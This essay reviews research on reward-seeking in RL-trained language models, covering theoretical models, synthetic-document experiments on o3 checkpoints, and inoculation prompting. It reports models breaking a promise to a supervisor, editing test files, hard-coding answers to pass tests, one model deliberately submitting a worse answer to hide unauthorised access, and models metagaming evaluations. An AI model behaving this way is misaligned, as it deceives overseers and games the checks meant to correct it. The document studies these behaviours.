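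### How variety could spread reward-seeking

The description-length account says little about an agent's habits of thought, which are the subject of *Physics of RL*. It loosely defines a reward-seeker as a model that habitually reasons about wanting reward in many environments and then acts on that reasoning. An environment here is one type of training task. In environment $i$, the model thinks about its reward in a share $p_i$ of its attempts and earns $s_i$ on average when it does. In its other attempts it uses what the post calls local skill, habits that work in that environment, and earns $\ell_i$. Its expected reward is the mixture

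$$R_i = p_i\,s_i + (1-p_i)\,\ell_i$$

Following the gradient of this sum changes the log-odds of reward-seeking in proportion to $p_i(1-p_i)(s_i-\ell_i)$, the same form as in the earlier button-pressing calculation. The post calls $s_i-\ell_i$ the skill gap, and reward-seeking grows as long as this gap is positive. Each skill also improves with practice, which it gets only in the attempts that use it. The post gives each skill a learnability, which determines how much it improves from a given amount of practice.

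With one environment, the local skill usually closes this gap before reward-seeking, which starts out rare, becomes common. Training on several environments changes this, because thinking about the grader in one environment makes the model more likely to think about it in others, while a local skill, such as a trick for one kind of puzzle, helps little elsewhere. The post shows that many similar environments behave like a single environment in which everything that transfers is easier to learn.

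A simplified version of the equations shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose the habit of thinking about the grader transfers fully between $D$ environments, local skills do not transfer at all, and skill at reward-seeking stays constant. Let $p_0$ be the starting probability of reward-seeking, and $G$ the skill gap added up over the time that the local skill needs to catch up. As long as reward-seeking is rare, each environment pushes it up by the same small amount, and it takes over before the gap closes if $D$ is larger than about

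$$D_{\text{crit}} \approx \frac{1}{p_0\,G}$$

With $G = 10$, a model that thinks about its reward in one attempt in 1,000 would need about 100 environments, and one that does so in one attempt in a million would need about 100,000. The model practises each local skill only in the environment that uses it, but it can practise thinking about the grader in all of them.

The post's simulations show the same kind of relationship, an approximately straight line when the starting probability and the critical number of environments are both plotted on logarithmic scales. This held when the environments varied randomly in their starting skills and in their similarity to one another, provided that reward-seeking gave an advantage on average and transferred no worse than local skill. The critical numbers themselves mean little because the scale for distances between environments was adjustable.

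*Physics of RL* notes that reward-seeking reasoning has emerged in at least one real training run, but it does not fit its model to any real run. It considers testing its assumptions on existing runs hopeless, because too much changes at once, and proposes building test cases from language models instead. Researchers would choose environments where thinking about the grader brings a known advantage, fine-tune a model to do so more often, and measure how much of the habit and the skill carries over to environments outside the training set. They could then check whether the habit grows faster when the skill gap is larger, and whether a model trained in more environments needs less of this fine-tuning for the habit to grow.

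### Reward-seeking that depends on local skill

The model assumes that practice at ordinary work does nothing for reward-seeking. This can't be quite right, since an agent that wants to pass its tests still has to write code. The author agrees and suggests a better model would let the reward-seeker's results improve along with ordinary skill. The author expects reward-seeking would then win more easily, because ordinary skill could never get far ahead of it.

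A commenter drew the opposite conclusion. If reward-seeking only works by borrowing the local skill, the model gains nothing from learning it as well, and the effort would be better spent on the local skill. The commenter's point is that the theoretical model contains no costs. Both conclusions follow if one writes the reward-seeker's result as

$$s = \ell + b - c$$

where $b$ is what the model gains by knowing about its grader and $c$ is what it loses by spending effort on that. If $c$ is zero, as in the post, the reward-seeker never falls behind. If $c$ is larger than $b$, it is always behind, and more environments would only make reward-seeking disappear faster.

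The size of $b$ depends on grading errors. In the earlier example with 10 faulty suites in 1,000 tasks, a skilled agent gains at most 0.01 per task by attending to the suite. Reward-seeking that is active on every task survives only if its drawbacks lower reward by less than that. A penalty on long reasoning, which the post itself mentions as an exception, might outweigh this gain. With perfect grading, knowledge of the grader would help a fully skilled agent only where the task description leaves open what the grader rewards. Grading errors therefore make it useful to think about the grader, and the variety of training tasks determines how far that habit spreads.

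For an agent that is still learning, $b$ can be much larger, because the agent can earn reward from thin tests on some tasks it can't yet solve. *Physics of RL* assumes such an early advantage in most of its examples. One reader of the post suggested that thinking about reward might also help a model find effective strategies sooner, but added that context-specific drives could just as well make the best strategies in their context easier to notice.

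### Other motives that apply everywhere

Another difficulty is that tendencies other than reward-seeking also transfer between environments. The commenter who raised the question of cost considered defining reward-seeking by its generality, but rejected the idea because arithmetic is useful in many environments too. So are some goals, such as "do what the user asked". That goal applies to essays, spreadsheets and software, and practice in one could strengthen it in the others.

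The theoretical model treats a general wish to help the user as local skill, just like a narrow habit of copying expected answers. It also doesn't separate good behaviour from bad. In reply to a question, the author wrote that a reward-seeker might behave perfectly well outside training, for instance if it asked itself what a good grader would reward. The argument from variety counts against narrow goals, but it gives no reason to expect training to favour the reward signal over an equally general intended outcome.

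Which of two general goals training favours depends on how common each is at the start and how much reward each earns. In Geodesic's theoretical model of a single task, when two strategies earn the same reward, the one that starts out more common grows relative to the other throughout training and ends up dominant. This suggests that if the two goals earn equal reward, a system that mostly tries to help the user when reinforcement learning begins will keep doing so.

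The result changes when the rewards differ. In one simulation, honest work succeeded on 80% of tasks and cheating always succeeded. A model that rarely cheated at the start learned to work honestly first. With further training it moved to cheating, because once honest work was common, cheating was the only way left to earn more. The good starting point delayed this change but did not prevent it. Geodesic also simulated training with small random samples of attempts, as in practice, instead of the average update. From the same starting point, some runs learned honest work and others learned to cheat in the same number of steps, depending on what they happened to try early on. When two goals are closely matched, the random seed could still determine which one the model learns.

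### Learning only from what the agent tries

In both models, the signal can start with a handicap and still win if it keeps a small advantage for long enough. Grading errors matter in either model only if a policy can learn to exploit them.

| | Marty and colleagues | *Physics of RL* |
|---|---|---|
| What the learner acquires | A rule that predicts labels | A habit of thinking about the grader |
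| The signal's handicap | A longer description | A small starting probability |
| What overcomes it | Many different examples on which the outcome rule is wrong | An advantage in reward that recurs across many environments |
| If both earn the same reward | The shorter rule wins | Reward-seeking wins only if it improves much faster |
| What the model omits | An agent that influences its own data | The cost of thinking about the grader, and other goals that apply everywhere |

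They disagree on how long a handicap lasts. Marty and colleagues' account concerns supervised learning, where the learner sees the right label whatever it predicted, so every disagreement between the test suite and the software counts against the outcome rule. At 1% disagreement, a signal rule that is 10 bits longer needs about 120 episodes to catch up, and one that is 20 bits longer needs about 250.

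In reinforcement learning, where the agent learns only from actions it has tried, a handicap of 10 bits corresponds to a starting probability of about 1 in 1,000. By the earlier button calculation, a strategy this rare with an advantage of 0.01 would need about 100,000 updates to become as common as the usual one. With 20 bits, it would need about 100 million. Each additional bit adds about 12 episodes in supervised learning but doubles the time in reinforcement learning. The exact figures depend on the step size and on a very simple policy, but the time would still grow linearly with the handicap in supervised learning and exponentially in reinforcement learning. The illustration's figure of 7,400 episodes is based on which rule describes the rewards in fewer bits, and an agent that never tries to satisfy a faulty suite could go on much longer without learning to.

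The equations of *Physics of RL* let a rare habit grow whenever it has an advantage, however small its starting probability. An experiment in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) suggests that in practice the habit may have to be common enough to be tried and rewarded during training. A language model had to choose between a key that usually worked and a hammer that was sometimes better. When the hammer had been rare in the text the model learned from, reinforcement learning cut the model's already small probability of choosing it by between a quarter and a half. Training kept rewarding the key, which crowded out the hammer before the model could discover when to use it. When that text showed a switch to the hammer in 1 of every 23 decisions, 9 out of 10 runs in one version of the experiment learned to make the switch.

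In Marty and colleagues' account, pretraining makes some rules easier to learn. In reinforcement learning, it also affects whether the agent will ever try a strategy.

The most direct evidence on variety comes from Yudelson and Ivanov's *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*. They trained two language models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, by reinforcement learning on varied coding environments where cheating could earn reward. They deliberately avoided having a few cheats that worked in every environment, and they did not teach the models about the cheats beforehand. Both models learned to cheat, and they also cheated more often than before training in environments they had not trained on.

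The models did best in environments that resembled their training or made the scoring obvious. Elsewhere they often tried one idea and gave up. Yudelson and Ivanov would have expected fairly even gains wherever reward was available if the models had acquired a general drive for reward. Their best guess is that the models learned a collection of transferable strategies and only a slight inclination to use them instead of doing honest work. They think a general drive would have been highly rewarded, so they attribute its absence partly to current models' limited ability to generalise.

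In the terms of *Physics of RL*, cheating here transferred more like a set of local skills than like a single habit. This is weak evidence against the prediction that variety produces reward-seeking. Almost all the environments were about software, the training included a slight penalty for length, and Yudelson and Ivanov can't rule out that a longer run would have produced a more consistent reward-seeker. The theoretical model is also hard to refute with this result. No one has measured how much reward-seeking transfers between real environments, so the experiment may have used fewer environments than the critical number.

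## What tests on language models show about reward-seeking

Yudelson and Ivanov's models learned to cheat on coding tasks, but the cheating alone could not show whether they were pursuing reward or had picked up a set of tricks. Good behaviour doesn't show whether a model is pursuing reward or the intended outcome either, because both goals can produce it while the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark and colleagues, a team from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tried to separate the two goals by changing what a model believes about its grader. For example, if an agent comes to believe that its unit tests no longer affect its reward, it will still run them to look for faults if it cares about the software, but has less reason to run them if it cares about the reward.

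By their definition, a model is reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change. The grader can be the reward process in training, an evaluation, or a monitor that watches the model in use. This definition covers more than the goal that Cohen and Turner argue about, since a model whose only goal is to look good to a monitor would also count.

### Implanting opposite beliefs

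The beliefs in this experiment were false and often absurd, for instance that OpenAI's leadership insists on for-loops. Stating them in the prompt would have been simplest, but a model would probably not have believed them. It might also have assumed that a stated conflict between grader and user was a test, and picked whatever answer it thought the testers wanted.

Højmark and colleagues used synthetic document fine-tuning instead. A language model writes many varied texts, such as blog posts, internal memos, news articles and academic papers, as if from a world in which the belief is true. The researchers then train the model they want to study to predict these texts, much as in pretraining. They used about 4,600 documents for each belief. The documents described what the grader rewards but never showed an AI system acting on it, because the model might have copied that behaviour.

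In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) had already used such documents to teach models what reward models, the networks that score answers in training, score highly. Højmark and colleagues report that the models then behaved accordingly, so a belief about what scores well can be enough to change a model's behaviour. The reason is less clear, since a model may be pursuing the score or may assume that people want whatever the reward model scores highly.

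In early trials, Højmark and colleagues implanted one authority's preference at a time and ran into a problem they call belief transfer. They took a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership and gave it documents about an invented European regulation that favours list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python. The model reasoned that the leadership must want to comply with the regulation, and switched to comprehensions.

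Their solution was to implant two conflicting preferences at once. One copy of the model reads documents in which the grader prefers double quotation marks and the leadership prefers single ones. Another copy reads documents with the preferences swapped. Let $p_1$ be the share of programs in which the first copy uses double quotes, and $p_2$ the share in which the second copy does. The measure is

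$$\text{gap} = \ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

A model that prefers double quotes regardless of what anyone wants uses them equally often in both copies, so its gap is zero. The gap is positive if the model follows the grader and negative if it follows the other authority. The researchers use log-odds because a rate near 0% or 100% has little room to move. On this scale, going from 90% to 99% is as large a change as going from 50% to about 92%.

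One experiment measured three coding choices that have no right answer: list comprehensions or loops, single or double quotes, and catching errors or stopping at them. It tested whether a model would follow the grader or one of three alternatives: the users of coding assistants, OpenAI's leadership, or European Union law. The law was a control, because the fictional Digital Code Clarity Act described in the documents would not normally matter to a model writing a short function. A model that followed the Act as readily as the grader would probably be responding to anything it had read recently.

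### Models with a known aim

Before relying on this measure, the researchers checked whether it could identify an aim they had planted. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, one to favour the grader, one the users and one the leadership. To make each version, they put the model in workspaces where documents expressed conflicting wishes, instructed it to serve the chosen authority, and kept the attempts in which it did. They then rewrote its reasoning so that the preference appeared to be its own, and fine-tuned the model on the edited attempts. When asked directly, the grader version named the grader as its aim 99% of the time, the leadership version named the leadership 94% of the time, and the user version named users 82% of the time.

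On short Python problems, the gap pointed to the right authority for all three versions. For the grader version, swapping the preferences of grader and users changed the rate of list comprehensions by 81 percentage points. On three other coding tasks, however, the user version leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers point out that the unmodified gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader, and that the user version favoured users more than the unmodified model did on all four tasks. That is a reasonable defence, but it means the sign of a single gap can mislead. A change in the gap between two versions of a model is better evidence, and the main results measure such changes.

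The document training also weakened the preference it was meant to reveal. In workspaces held out from training, the three versions acted for their own authority in 67% to 72% of cases before the document training and 37% to 46% afterwards. The later rate was still about three times the rate for either of the other authorities. Højmark and colleagues add that a preference instilled with a little fine-tuning may be shallower than one that develops over a long training run, so success on these models doesn't guarantee success on others.

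### Four stages of one training run

OpenAI trained its reasoning model o3 with a long run of reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, and the run included no safety training. The researchers took four checkpoints, versions of the model saved at successive stages of this run, and fine-tuned 36 copies of each, one for every combination of six pairs of authorities, three features and two directions. They then scored each copy only on the style of the code it wrote in 14 tasks, although ten of these put the model in an awkward position, for example by asking it to file an airline's compliance report when honest figures would ground the fleet.

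Averaged over all 14 tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew from the early to the late checkpoint, whichever authority the grader was paired with. The estimated probability of a real increase was more than 99.9% for each of the three pairs. Pairs without the grader changed much less. The gap between users and EU law probably grew too (98%), but only slightly. So later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to any authority they read about.

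The results varied by task. On short Python problems the increase was clear against all three opponents. On 133 programming exercises that the model works through as an agent, the probability of an increase was only 60% to 81%. On a task that mixes code with a moral dilemma, the gap between grader and users more likely shrank than grew. The programming exercises are the closest of these tasks to a coding agent's ordinary work, but they give some of the weakest evidence of an increase. Højmark and colleagues suggest that such tasks may elicit less reward-seeking, or that the model may not think of the implanted beliefs while doing them.

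The gap could have grown for other reasons, such as later checkpoints mentioning the documents' content more often in their reasoning. Among the longest fifth of reasoning traces in the ten awkward tasks, the share that mentioned it rose from about 1% to 11%. The gap still grew among attempts in which the model recalled the preferences correctly, but these made up at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's attempts in each of those ten tasks. The gap also grew when traces of similar length were compared.

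One largely untested explanation is that a model that thinks more like a programmer might recall the grader's preferences more easily without wanting to please it, because a grader is closer in meaning to code than a company's leadership is. The researchers propose pitting the grader against the official Python style guide but have not done so. They think the ten awkward tasks make this explanation less likely because those tasks are not routine programming. But the outcome measured on those tasks is still code style, so I would not give that argument much weight.

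### A promise to a supervisor

A model's choice of quotation marks matters little. To see whether beliefs about the grader also affect honesty, the researchers wrote documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and a second set with the roles reversed. They tested the early and late checkpoints on a task in which the model needs a restricted editing tool to write a program. To get the necessary rights, it must promise a supervisor never to use that tool.

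| Checkpoint | Promise broken when the grader rewards completion | Promise broken when the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | about 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | about 68 |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it had read any documents, so believing that the grader rewards completion did not make it less honest. The large change came from believing that the grader rewards honesty. The late checkpoint nearly stopped breaking its promise when the grader demanded honesty, but the same demand from the leadership had almost no effect.

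The early checkpoint broke its promise much less often after reading either set of documents. Højmark and colleagues suspect that thousands of texts about honesty and commitments make any model more honest, regardless of who the texts say wants honesty. This effect would lower the rate of promise-breaking for both sets, so the difference between the two rates is more trustworthy than either rate alone.

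In one transcript, which the researchers chose for its clarity, the late checkpoint reasoned that the leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure even if the task gets done, but that the grader would run unit tests, which would fail if the model kept its promise. It promised not to use the tool and then used it. The pattern also appeared in a task about falsifying regulatory reports, where the gap was small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one.

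These results don't meet Turner's criterion for a reward optimiser. Breaking the promise earned approval from the grader, but it also got the program written, so the model never had to choose between reward and a finished task. The results also don't distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake (terminal reward-seeking) from one that uses it to gain something later (instrumental reward-seeking).

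### Models trained to cheat

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models trained by Redwood Research. These were versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 that had learned to edit the test files during reinforcement learning on coding tasks graded by unit tests. Højmark and colleagues gave these models and their unmodified originals the same documents about coding style.

On short Python problems, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style (comprehensions or loops) rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so Højmark and colleagues conclude that the models had acquired a broad tendency to satisfy the grader, not just a few particular cheats. The difference between the two models matches Redwood's impression that gpt-oss-120b had absorbed the training more deeply. But the documents described OpenAI's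 grader and leadership, which may have little relevance to a model from another company.

Yudelson and Ivanov, who trained the same two base models to cheat, inferred only a slight general inclination. The two interpretations can both be right. A model can switch to double quotes without effort as soon as it remembers that the grader favors them, but finding a new way to cheat in an unfamiliar environment takes persistence and skill. A model could therefore be very sensitive to a known preference of its grader and still give up after one attempt when it has to find the reward for itself.

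The document training again changed the models it was used to measure. Afterwards, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b edited the test file in 2% of attempts at a task with an impossible test, no more often than the unmodified model. But it still cheated by writing special cases into its program, which got the impossible test to pass in 39% of attempts, compared with 16% for the unmodified model.

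### When the prompt states the conflict

Developers could skip the documents and the fine-tuning if stating the preferences in the prompt worked as well. Højmark and colleagues tried prompting the o3 checkpoints this way. They first had to instruct the models to think about each authority's wishes, because otherwise the models often ignored the stated preferences and just wrote the code.

Both checkpoints then leaned towards the grader under every condition, but the late one did not lean further. The early checkpoint leaned further when the preferences appeared in the system or developer instructions, and results were mixed when they appeared in the user's message. In five other tests, the grader's preference was stated or a grading script was hidden in the workspace. The early checkpoint seemed more reward-seeking on two of them, the late one on two, and they tied on the last.

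The researchers blame metagaming, which is reasoning about the oversight behind a scenario instead of the scenario itself. Metagaming became more common over the o3 training run. In one transcript, the late checkpoint inferred that the grader wanted double quotes, considered whether the exercise was testing its loyalty to OpenAI, and used single quotes. GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, favoured the grader over the two opponents by 19 and 40 points when the preferences were in the user's message. When the researchers added one line of text hinting at a hidden purpose, the gaps became −9 and −5. The late o3 checkpoint was also worse at following instructions in general, which would shrink its gaps whatever its goals.

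This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The o3 checkpoints seldom recognised the test explicitly and then chose against the grader. Part of the reason for distrusting the prompt-based results is that they contradict the expectation that reinforcement learning increases reward-seeking, which is the claim at issue. A reader without that expectation would see that both methods found reward-seeking in both checkpoints but gave different results on whether it increased. The case for an increase therefore depends on the documents, and on the assumption that they change only the beliefs they are meant to change.

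### What the models remember

The o3 checkpoints could answer direct questions about the implanted beliefs accurately at every stage, but they did not use those beliefs as reliably during tasks. When the late checkpoint brought up the documents while writing code, it almost always mentioned the grader and hardly ever the users, the leadership or EU law. In the promise task, Kimi K2.5 mentioned what it had read about error handling in only about 1% of attempts, and its error-handling style did not change.

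A model's priorities may affect what it recalls. The gpt-oss-120b version trained to please the leadership recalled what EU law preferred only 27% of the time after reading about both authorities, but every time after reading only the documents about EU law. In 18% of answers to questions about the law, it recalled both preferences and then answered with the leadership's. Højmark and colleagues argue that such errors reflect the model's priorities, since the authority it recalls best is usually the one it serves.

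A gap near zero is hard to interpret because the researchers had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked. On an unfamiliar model, a null result could mean either that the model does not seek reward or that it did not recall the beliefs. The researchers also measured most rates on a single fine-tuned copy. In a check on a smaller model with an earlier recipe, five repeats gave rates between 82% and 86%, but the five sets of documents overlapped by more than 80%, so the true variation is probably larger.

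The evidence that reward-seeking grows comes from one run of one family of models, on fairly short coding tasks. Højmark and colleagues' results also vary with the task, the wording and the place where a preference appears. They chose coding because they expected reward-seeking to be strongest there, since reinforcement learning on code involves visible tests and heavy training. Their claims therefore cover only that kind of task.

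### Awareness that never reaches the text

Developers can also inspect a model's internal activity during training, and they publish some of their findings in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. According to Højmark and colleagues' summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8, early snapshots of the model speculated about what a grader probably checked and adapted their answers. A monitor of the model's internal activity also found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes where neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned grading. The newsletter article *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward* adds that, according to Anthropic, the model's better recognition of tests did not affect its behaviour.

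An outcome-directed agent may also know that someone will score its work, so awareness of a grader does not show that a model wants to please it. An experiment on Claude Fable 5, which Højmark and colleagues also summarise, is more telling. Anthropic trained simple decoders on the model's activity and found that its representations of environments that were easy to cheat differed from those of other environments. This difference, and the unspoken reasoning about graders, grew during training. When Anthropic suppressed the model's representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

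This suggests the model was using its concept of a grader to earn reward. The drop in reward would be weaker evidence if the same representation also encoded what the task required, or if interfering with the model made its work worse in general.

According to a summary of the same card by the company Digital Applied (2026), about 24% of training episodes in coding environments with a high risk of cheating showed hidden awareness of grading, and 6% involved active exploitation. In real use the share fell to about 3%. The awareness affected how the model presented its work, such as how much it hedged, but not the code. These figures are second-hand, and the 24% covers only risky environments, so comparing it with the 5% for Opus 4.8 would not show a trend. The fall in real use fits the idea that reward-seeking depends on context.

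Some behaviour suggests that a model is attending to its grader, even without evidence from the model's internals. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's account of Claude Mythos Preview, which gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". They also cite an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. The model hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what was in a hidden test suite, and METR recorded its highest cheating rate yet for a public model on that set-up.

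The LessWrong post *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* criticises Anthropic's methods. It argues that monitoring a model's written reasoning misses whatever the model does not write down, and that the card underestimates how often the model recognises evaluations. Most of the evaluators were also models from the same family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The post concludes that the card states some verdicts more confidently than its methods justify, without concluding that the model is unsafe.

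### Changing the instructions during training

If a model's behaviour depends on how it interprets its situation, developers might be able to change what it learns from a faulty grader by changing its training instructions. Inoculation prompting applies this idea by asking for the unwanted behaviour in the training prompt, for example by telling the model to write the expected answers into its program. Cheating then counts as following instructions. After training, the developers remove the request and hope the model no longer cheats.

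Training with an inoculation prompt, which asks the model to cheat, is underspecified. "Always cheat" and "cheat when the prompt asks for it" fit the training data equally well, and they differ only when the prompt doesn't ask for cheating. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes a test in which Qwen 2 7B, a small language model, was fine-tuned entirely on examples of cheating. After training with an inoculation prompt, the model cheated less and solved more problems correctly than after the same training without one. The researchers think it still learned useful things from the examples, such as correct syntax. Four instructions unrelated to cheating worked much worse.

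*Countdown-Code* (2026) tests models that solve arithmetic puzzles by writing code and can tamper with the file that checks it. Two models with 7 and 8 billion weights cheated almost every time when the prompt contained the training instruction, and almost never without it. The paper concludes that the cheating was tied to the prompt and not deeply internalised. This doesn't show that the models were pursuing the intended outcome, because a reward-seeking model could also treat the instruction as a sign that its grader tolerates cheating, and avoid cheating when the instruction is missing.

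Results from reinforcement learning are less encouraging. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites a finding by Wong and colleagues that inoculation prompting protects only partly against reward hacking in this setting. It also cites Riché and Warncke, who attribute part of the effect to having any fixed prompt in training, whatever its content. Another finding it cites is that sentences resembling an inoculation prompt can trigger misaligned behaviour even when they mean the opposite. If so, the models have partly learned a shortcut, because they respond to the form of the instruction instead of its meaning. Højmark and colleagues also note that the method can still lead to undesirable generalisation.

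Anthropic has nevertheless used inoculation prompting in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, according to the same review. Mythos Preview is the model that disguised its access to the correct answers, so the method did not remove all such behaviour.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes a method related to inoculation prompting, which tries to stop faulty rewards from affecting how a model behaves in use. The new method keeps a link between rewards and behaviour, and labels the training data with the kind of evaluation involved, so that the model can learn how behaviour under weak feedback relates to the behaviour its developers want. It uses a model's tendency to adapt to its evaluator, which Højmark and colleagues would like to detect and reduce. So far, only two deliberately small experiments support the proposal.

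Developers could also try to inoculate a model by changing its beliefs, without any instruction in the prompt. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested this by training Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, on about 56,000 synthetic documents of the kind Højmark and colleagues used. The documents presented cheating as compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find and fix weak points in their environments. According to the paper's full title, this did not protect the model from the wider misalignment that reward hacking can cause.

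This result is also relevant to the o3 experiments, because they depend on a model acting on beliefs it learned from documents. The two training methods differ in ways that may matter. *Shallow Beliefs* mixed its documents with ordinary pretraining text and put a marker in front of each one. Højmark and colleagues dropped both practices because they found that models trained with them could recite the implanted beliefs but often failed to use them in a task.
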